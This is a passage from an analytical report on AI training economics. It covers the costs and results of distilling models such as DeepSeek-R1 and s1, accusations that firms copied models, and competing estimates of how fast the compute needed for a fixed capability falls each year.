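Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. A weak model rarely succeeds, so it has trouble starting to learn this way. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

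The search succeeded with a much larger model. R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 rounds of training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At $2 per GPU-hour, this run cost $202,000, and all the reasoning training behind the final model, R1, cost $294,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

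To train the student models, DeepSeek spent $10,000 of that sum collecting about 805,000 worked examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which it sampled several solutions and kept the correct ones. The rest were tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and cost just over a cent each, about what the Stanford group had paid for answers of under 100 words. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

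| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (easier maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
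| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Teacher, R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by a wide margin at competition maths but was well behind on science and programming. As with the ChatGPT copies, students gained most where the examples were concentrated (half were maths problems) and where they did not need much factual knowledge. The underlying model still mattered, since 32-billion-parameter Qwen matched 70-billion-parameter Llama at maths after training on the same examples.

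DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn the behaviour on its own. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems.

| Training of the 32B base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
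| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on every test and used far less computing. But the student's score depends partly on discoveries that only the larger model had made, and those cost money too. *DeepSeek-R1* draws the same distinction. It calls distillation economical and effective, but says further advances will probably need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

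### A thousand examples

Within weeks, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small amount of copying can be enough. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write its reasoning and answer for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, sorted the rest by subject, and picked 1,000 that were varied and difficult. Tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

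The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems solved to 15. This is slightly above the score DeepSeek got from 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. Muennighoff and colleagues then got the model to solve two more problems by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end its reasoning, which made it check its work. The final score of 56.7% was one problem short of the teacher's 60.0%.

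The $14, like Alpaca's $600, covers only the last step. It leaves out the 58,000 teacher answers the group collected but did not use, the grading and sorting, and the Qwen model itself. The selection mattered, because training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave a score of only 36.7%.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model had already learned to reason from the large amounts of reasoning in its original training, and that tuning only activated this ability. Before tuning, the model already solved 84.0% of the problems in MATH-500. Tuning worked even though, by the group's own grading, only 53.6% of the teacher's 1,000 answers were correct, so the student can hardly have learned mainly facts or results from them. It seems to have learned to reason at length, try alternatives and check its work.

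This habit helped more than extra attempts. The untuned model did not catch up with the tuned one even when it answered each question up to 64 times and took a majority vote. DeepSeek provides separate evidence that a model can develop the habit without a teacher model. It chose a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model from August 2024, before o1 existed, so that the training data could not include a reasoning model's output. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own tuned version.

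One of the main results Muennighoff and colleagues presented for s1, that accuracy rises with longer thinking, does not depend on distillation. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same rise in models trained without distillation, and traced most of it to cutting answers short at the low end of thinking length. The jump from 8 problems to 15 is separate from this effect.

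### What the next teacher adds

If copying a stronger model gives a one-off gain, training on more of its answers should soon stop helping. Muennighoff and colleagues checked this by training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000. The training took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem, a difference well within chance. Gudibande and colleagues had earlier seen the same levelling off in models trained on ChatGPT's output.

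A better teacher did help. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other open students with 32 billion parameters, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, each trained on 17,000 examples. Sky-T1's examples came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen developers, and Bespoke-32B's came from R1. The last column of this table shows how much of the gap between the untuned Qwen model's 26.7% and the teacher's score each student closed.

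| Teacher | Teacher's AIME 2024 score | Student | Examples | Student's score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | s1, without added "Wait" | 1,000 | 50.0% | 70% |
| R1 | 79.8% | Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 69% |
| R1 | 79.8% | DeepSeek's 32B student | 805,000 | 72.6% | 86% |

Switching the teacher from QwQ to R1 raised the student's score by 20 points with the same number of examples. Increasing the examples from 17,000 to 805,000 with the same teacher added 9 points. The comparison is rough, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, the scores come from different groups, and DeepSeek started from an untuned version of Qwen. Still, the first three students closed almost the same share of very different gaps. Muennighoff and colleagues also got a better model when they kept their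 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's answers with R1's.

These results suggest a series of one-off drops, one for each better teacher. Let *b* be the student's score before training, *T* the teacher's score and *k* the share of the gap that distillation closes. The student then reaches

*b* + *k*(*T* − *b*).

With *k* at 0.7 and *b* at 26.7%, a teacher that scores 60% produces a student that scores 50%, and a teacher that scores 80% produces one that scores 64%. At these values of *k* and *b*, the student's score rises only if the teacher's score, *T*, rises, so the trend depends on teachers continuing to improve.

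Later research shows that *k* is not a constant. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes training on long reasoning from strong models as the main approach for small students, but cites findings that small students learn better from short solutions and do not always gain from the strongest teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) summarizes studies in which the best teacher was one suited to the task, and others in which too wide a gap between teacher and student made the student worse. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the reliability of a teacher's probabilities, including when it is unsure, often matters more than its raw accuracy.

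Experiments with on-policy distillation point to the same limit. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that distillation succeeds when the teacher's reasoning is compatible with the student's and the teacher has capabilities that the student's training did not already cover. A higher test score does not guarantee the second condition. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared teachers for very small models. A 0.6-billion-parameter student got a more useful signal from itself, when shown a correct solution, than from any larger model. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher was best on one of the tests.

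Distillation can produce large gains when the student has enough capacity. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to students that had already learned from worked examples, and tested them on three sets of maths problems, including AIME 2026. With a majority vote over several answers, the 4-billion-parameter student improved from 65.6% to 79.2%, while the 0.6-billion-parameter student barely changed, going from 40.0% to 39.8%. So below some student size a better teacher makes little difference, which limits how far this method can lower the cost of an ability.

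### When a student surpasses its teacher

The conditional reading would weaken if students could regularly overtake their teachers, because progress could then continue without anyone paying for a stronger teacher. Gudibande and colleagues thought a copy could be only about as capable as the model it imitates, but there are exceptions.

A student can win overall by being better on part of the work. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) makes this precise for models that specialise in one field. It divides the possible inputs into those on which the student makes smaller errors than the teacher and those on which the teacher does better. Let *a* be the student's total advantage on the first group. On the second group, the student falls short by an amount *ε* that no number of examples can remove, because the student is too small, and by a further amount that shrinks as the number of examples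 *n* grows. The student surpasses its teacher if

*a* > *ε* + *K*/*n*^α,

where *K* grows with the complexity of the student and α sets how fast examples help. Take an invented case in which half of an insurer's questions concern its own policies. If the student gets 5% of those wrong and the teacher 12%, while on the other half the student gets 10% wrong and the teacher 8%, the student's overall error is 7.5% and the teacher's 10%. The advantage comes from the insurer's own data, which the teacher never had.

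Discarding wrong answers also helps, because the student then learns only from the teacher's correct ones. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt, but it solves 90.0% of them at least once in 64 attempts. A developer who can check the answers could in principle collect correct solutions to that 90.0%. When making R1, DeepSeek similarly kept correct solutions from an intermediate version and retrained the base model on them, along with other material. The retrained version scored 33.2% on difficult programming problems, compared with 30.4% for the version that supplied the solutions, and the two scored about the same on problems of medium difficulty. The gain is small, and the method needs problems whose answers a program or another model can verify.

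The clearest exception is in training base models. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), weaker teachers improved stronger students at this stage, and strengthening the teacher beyond a certain point made the student worse. This is useful at the frontier, where the best available teacher is often a previous-generation model smaller than the one being trained. But reaching the frontier is still expensive, because a student that surpasses its teacher needs a large training run of its own, and the teacher only makes that run more productive.

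### Whether teachers will stay available

Repeated cost drops also require that developers have access to each new teacher model. In 2026, the companies with the strongest models complained publicly that competitors were copying them on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which would be about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Anthropic also called distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

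OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting a model's reasoning to methods that combine invented data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, which quotes the letter. The article adds that many people accuse the US companies of training on other people's work without permission.

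In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names six companies and describes copying US models as the core of their development strategy, which shortens development and lowers training costs. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies allege that by mid-2026 one of the companies, Z.AI, had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both far newer than the teacher models used in early 2025. The article also reports that the agencies dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because, they say, it leaves out the true cost of data obtained from US models.

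Competitors and one government make these claims, and China rejects them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). If the claims about DeepSeek are right, R1 was itself trained partly on another model's output, and its $294,000 figure understates what its reasoning cost to develop. The number of exchanges suggests that developers find it worth paying to copy from new models, which they would have little reason to do if a first round of copying had exhausted the gains, but it doesn't show how much the copying improved any model.

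Contracts and regional limits already forbid much of the copying, and the advisory recommends stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of heavy use. It also recommends showing suspected copiers less of a model's reasoning or giving them weaker answers. Such measures can also affect honest customers, who want full answers and easy access. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues judged that the defences then available reduced performance too much to be practical. Tom's Hardware notes that copiers can also get around restrictions by buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

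Restrictions can make copying slower and more expensive, but they apply only to models that a company keeps on its own servers. DeepSeek published R1's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use them, so the savings it made possible will remain even if every company blocks copying through its service. Developers can also train models on the output of later open-weight models. The US company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Effective restrictions would therefore matter mainly for abilities that no open-weight model yet has.

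## How fast the computing needed for training falls

Copying a stronger model lowers costs again only when a better teacher model becomes available, whereas better training methods can lower them without one. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, the bill for chip time halves. Several groups have estimated how fast training methods improve, and their central estimates range from under 2-fold to almost 60-fold a year, largely because they measured different things.

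### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so LLaMA 7B took about 6 × 6.7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4 × 10²² operations. If a new method produced an equally good model with 10²² operations, its gain would be 4. If two methods cut different kinds of waste, their gains multiply, so adding a second method with a gain of 1.5 would bring the total to 6. People at AI companies also call this factor a compute multiplier, because a developer with the same budget can train as if the budget were that many times larger.

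Researchers report how fast the compute needed for a fixed performance falls as either a factor per year or a halving time, the number of months it takes to fall by half. A halving time of *h* months equals a factor of 2^(12/*h*) a year, so 16 months corresponds to 1.7-fold a year and eight months to 2.8-fold. These rates leave out chip prices, so the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls faster than the compute whenever the price per operation also falls.

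### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate in 2020. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and measured how much computing it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best program of 2012 at classifying the photographs in ImageNet. By 2019, the amount needed had fallen 44-fold. That corresponds to halving every 16 months, according to *Revisiting algorithmic progress* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and the computing behind them.

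Holding the ability fixed in this way closely follows the definition of fixed-capability cost, but the measured saving in compute depends on which level of accuracy the researchers pick. An old method can reach an easy level with a little extra compute, so newer methods appear to save little. At a hard level, the old method might need vastly more compute or never get there, so the saving looks enormous.

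### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate for language models, which is that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months. The researchers measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. They gathered losses from about 200 papers, covering three standard collections of text, and tested 25 models themselves. In total, 231 models had enough information to use.

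They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. The second term is the error due to having too few parameters, and the third is the error due to having too little text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues augmented this law by treating better methods as if they were extra parameters and extra text. After *t* years of progress at rates *u* and *v*, the loss is

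*L* = *E* + *A*/(*Ne*^(*ut*))^α + *B*/(*De*^(*vt*))^β.

If a model from 2022 has a lower loss than a model from 2018 with the same *N* and *D*, only *u* and *v* can account for the difference in the equation. Because training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the two rates add up, and the compute needed halves every ln 2/(*u* + *v*) years. For example, if better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12 months, the compute needed would halve every eight months.

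The researchers tried about 90 versions of this equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the estimates from different versions gave 7.5 months and a range of 1.7 to 22.5, which the abstract rounds to 8 months and 2 to 22. The preprint had reported a much narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, although a 95% interval should be wider than a 90% one. In a later review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, attributed the wider range to updated data and noted that the central estimate had stayed the same. A halving time of 2 to 22 months means that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 64 and about 1.5 each year. The researchers were sceptical of the fast end of this range.

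A simpler check showed slower progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for later models that matched two earlier language models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and compared how much compute each had used. The halving times were 11.7 and 16.6 months, or 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the AlexNet result. They relied on the fitted law because so few models could be matched this way. But the fitted law, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, and no newer model in the data matches an older one with even 10,000 times less compute. One reason for the gap may be that some inventions are scale-dependent, meaning they save much more compute in large models than in small ones. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the gains it measured to two such inventions.

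The study offers some evidence about whether gains recur. It split the period at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and estimated the rate of progress before and after. Progress was slightly faster after every cut-off, but the difference was clear only for 2017. A single early burst of invention followed by a stall would have produced slower progress in the later years, although the data were too thin to detect modest changes. The trend may still depend on growing compute, because the compute used in training doubled about every six months over the same years. That growth also makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger compute budgets.

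The estimate covers only the original training of base models, not instruction tuning or reasoning training. It also cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of better data.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Loss on encyclopaedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write a program or solve a maths problem. Tests of those skills have a different drawback: new models soon score near the maximum, and the record stops. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests to get a longer record. They assumed that a model with capability *C* gets a score of

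σ(*a*(*C* − *d*))

on a test of difficulty *d*. The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0% to 100%, and *a* sets how steeply. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took some of the same tests link the rest together, so a 2023 model and a 2025 model can have places on one scale without ever having taken the same test. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models.

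They then related capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *q*.

Here *k* is the capability gained from extra compute when the recipe stays the same, and *q* is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of *k* is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each of which applied one recipe at several sizes. Among frontier models, excluding those known to be distilled, *q* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted only the same capability could therefore reduce ln *F* by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, which cuts compute by a factor of *e*^1.77, or about 6.

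The result depends heavily on *k*, which was estimated from only 12 models. A lower *k* means extra compute achieved less, so better recipes must have achieved more. The estimated yearly fall is 4-fold using LLaMA 2 alone, 5-fold using LLaMA and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 estimate differed, and they trusted it less.

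The estimate also changed with the choice of models. Following the best recipe at each date, instead of the most capable model, raised it to 9-fold. Including distilled models gave about 5-fold, which surprisingly was no higher than without them, even though distillation should make training look more efficient. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the group classed as undistilled may have included some distilled models.

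### Why catching up can be faster

The highest estimates are for catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has reached it. Catch-up can be measured from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is instead how much new methods improve the best models for a given amount of compute. Measuring that properly would require knowing how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it.

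Catch-up is likely to be faster, partly because followers can train on the first model's output. Epoch AI's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 30-fold saving doesn't count the teacher's own training, and neither does Alpaca's $600. Distillation also doesn't help the developer of the strongest model build a better one with the same compute. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how the first developer reached it.

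The first model recorded at a given capability level may also have used more training compute than it needed. Among the models analysed in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 45 points on an index of test scores, although MIRI left out some earlier models, such as OpenAI's o1, because it lacked good estimates of their training compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less estimated training compute, even though nobody had discovered a much better training method in that week.

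The estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The team took test scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. At five-point intervals on the index, it listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Across these lines, which cover models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall in compute was 16-fold a year. An average of the slopes, weighted by the team's judgement, gave a 57-fold fall a year, which is the source of the title.

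The weighted average of 57-fold a year depends largely on one score level. At 45 points, the line fitted to six models released within seven months gives a fall of about 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold, while the median stays near 16-fold. A line fitted over a short period can give absurd rates. Ho's review notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

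Selecting the model with the least training compute at each date tends to pick out models whose compute was underestimated. MIRI found that an early version of its analysis gave a fall of 200-fold a year because of a few wrong entries in the database. After correcting them, it repeated the analysis with one model removed at a time and concluded that outliers were not the main cause of the high rates. Its comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also supports a rapid fall in the compute needed. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better on the tests and took about a tenth of the training compute. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run and offsets part of the apparent saving in training.

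A critic of the method argued in a comment on the post that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests. The critic still forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the year to September 2026, not far from MIRI's forecast of 20-fold, which had an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix and found a median of about 10-fold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold, but they considered it less reliable than their main approach.

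### Differences between developers

A yearly rate for the whole field hides large differences among the models of any one year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

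ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ *c* + period + developer + remainder,

where *y* is the score and *c* is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures what each does better or worse than others. The coefficient 0.79 converts these terms into compute. If a developer's term is 0.79, its models do as well as those of a developer in the comparison group that uses ten times as much compute.

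Shared progress raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are 19.5 months apart, so efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year. The differences among developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After adjusting for release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. That gap equals about three years of shared progress, so comparing two individual models reveals very little about the trend.

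The developer term includes better data and stronger teacher models, and the remainder includes tuning for particular subjects, so the "secret sauce" in the title may not be a secret algorithm. On a separate maths test, the 90th and 10th percentiles differed by a factor of 186, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on maths.

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest amount of training compute used to reach a fixed, low score (15% after adjusting for guesses). Among major developers, this minimum fell 50-fold from January 2023, or at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year. The second figure is less reliable because adding more developers tends to lower the minimum even without progress. The training compute of frontier models, by contrast, grew nearly 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 80–90% of their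 performance.

### Whether the estimates are biased

If developers differ this much, the augmented scaling law is wrong to assume that they all have equally good methods at a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result. Developers test methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and text to use in a large run, so these amounts depend on how good their methods are, which the data do not record.

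The direction of the error depends on how developers respond. If those with the best methods also use the most text, the fitted equation attributes some of the methods' gains to the text and underestimates progress. If a developer with excellent methods can instead lead the field with modest amounts of text while its rivals need enormous amounts, text appears less useful than it is. The equation then attributes too much to the passage of time and overestimates progress. Whitfill considers both cases plausible.

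Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of progress in the use of text by a factor of about nine. Their estimate is inversely proportional to β, which measures how much extra text helps in the scaling law. Their fit put β at about 0.04, but experiments that hold methods fixed put it at about 0.37. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for other reasons. Their paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

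Whitfill also generated artificial data in which progress was set at 45% a year. The fitted equation gave 93% when better methods tended to be used with less text (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to be used with more (a correlation of 0.5). The exact estimates depend on how much methods vary in quality, which he had to assume.

If the estimated rate for language models were nine times too high on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed would halve every 72 months instead of every eight, a fall of only 11% a year. That is hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons of matched models, which gave halving times of 12 to 17 months without using β. In his review, Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still thought a rate of several-fold a year likely because different methods give similar results. He cites gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model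 from OpenAI that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored much higher on MMLU. That comparison implies a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Ho's best guess, including all later stages of training, was 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or looking for cases in which something unrelated to the quality of methods changed how much compute developers used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly addresses the problem by using single-recipe families, because differences in method cannot distort *k* within a family. However, families from one company may be a poor guide to other developers' models.

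### DeepSeek-V3 and the existing trend

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, at about $5.6 million. At its rate of $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for 2.8 million GPU-hours, about 34 times as many as Meta used for LLaMA 7B. The figure leaves out staff, earlier research and trial runs, and the reasoning training that turned V3 into R1. If the US security agencies are right, it also leaves out the true cost of data taken from American models.

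The omitted trial runs could easily have cost more than the final run. If the final run took 18% to 24% of V3's total chip time, as final runs did for LLaMA and the model family that Morrison and colleagues studied, developing V3 took $23 million to $31 million worth of chip time.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's $5.6 million cost was close to the existing trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him putting the pace of improvement at "maybe ~4x/year". At that rate, matching a year-old model should cost about a quarter as much as the original did, and less if the new model is somewhat weaker. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and offered the number as a guess, so it needs an independent check.

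GPT-4 allows a rough comparison. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 21 months before DeepSeek released V3. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, while DeepSeek's figure for V3 is $5.6 million, so the cost fell about 3.1-fold a year. But DeepSeek used rental prices, which on average give estimates about twice as high as Cottier and colleagues' method. Doubling GPT-4's cost to $80 million makes the fall about 4.6-fold a year. Amodei's guess lies between the two rates. Both rates include the effect of cheaper chips as well as better methods. If V3 was more capable than the first GPT-4, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability fell faster than these rates suggest.

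Ho argues in a review that DeepSeek's rapid progress from V3 to a rival of OpenAI's o1 is easier to explain if the compute needed for training falls several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also relied on distillation.

### Which rates can be compared

| Estimate | Period | Fall in compute per year | Ability held fixed | What the rate includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | Better methods, re-implemented by the researchers |
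| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, fitted law | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Loss on three text collections | Original training only, averaged over the field |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, matched models | 2019–2023 | 1.7-fold to 2.0-fold | Loss of Megatron-LM and ALiBi | Original training only |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | up to 2025 | about 6-fold (1 to 50) | Capability score from 38 tests | Frontier models, without known distillation |
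| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold | Score on MMLU-Pro | Progress common to all developers |
| Mertens and colleagues, smallest model | 2023–2025 | at least 6-fold | 15% on MMLU-Pro | Catch-up by major developers |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold | Levels of a ten-test index | Catch-up, including distillation |
| Amodei | 2025 | about 4-fold | not specified | Informal guess |

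The fitted law of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues and the shared progress measured by Mertens and colleagues are the most similar estimates. Both describe average improvement across many developers at a given amount of compute, and they agree at 3-fold to 3.5-fold a year despite using different tests and mostly different years. MIRI's median is comparable to the smallest-model figure from Mertens and colleagues and to the 10-fold median in the appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, since all three track the model that reaches a known level with the least training compute.

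The jump from the earlier 3-fold figure to MIRI's 57-fold does not show that progress sped up, because the two figures cover different periods, tests and stages of training. MIRI's figure also measures catch-up rather than average progress. Catch-up rates include savings from copying stronger models, and those savings recur only while someone keeps training stronger models to copy.

None of the compute rates can be compared directly with a fall in dollar cost, because the price of computing can also change. If chips double in performance per dollar every two years, as in Pilz and colleagues' example, the price of an operation falls about 1.4-fold each year. If the compute needed for training also falls 3-fold each year, the cost of training falls about 4.2-fold.

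## Whether the training gains come from a few inventions

A training gain of, say, 3-fold a year could come from many small inventions or from a few large ones with long gaps between them. It could also come from one old invention that saves more as training runs grow, which would keep the measured rate high even without new inventions.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the fitted law of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023.

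### Removing one improvement at a time

Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, or a close variant of it. A Transformer predicting the next token can use every earlier token in its input directly. The leading design before it, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size.

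Developers have changed many parts of the Transformer since 2017. To measure the effect of these changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version and compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same loss.

| Part | Modern version | Older or simpler version | Compute saved |
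|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the numbers inside the model | Before each layer's calculation | After it | 1.87-fold |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW, with a separate step size for each parameter | SGD, with one step size for all | 1.67-fold |
| Encoding of each token's position | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, applied within each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
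| Schedule for shrinking the step size | Cosine | Two alternatives | under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold saving. But the complete modern Transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of each design work well together. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, so a test that swapped only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

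The size of this shortfall is uncertain. Multiplying the separate savings from four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 gives a 3.55-fold saving. The saving from using all four together was 1.33-fold when the researchers compared fitted curves, but 2.7-fold when they compared individual training runs.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (described below), 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

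### Savings that grow with compute

The missing savings might come from scale-dependent gains, which small models would not show in full. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such gains by training LSTMs and Transformers at a dozen or more sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters. For each design, they recorded the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute *C*, and fitted the curve

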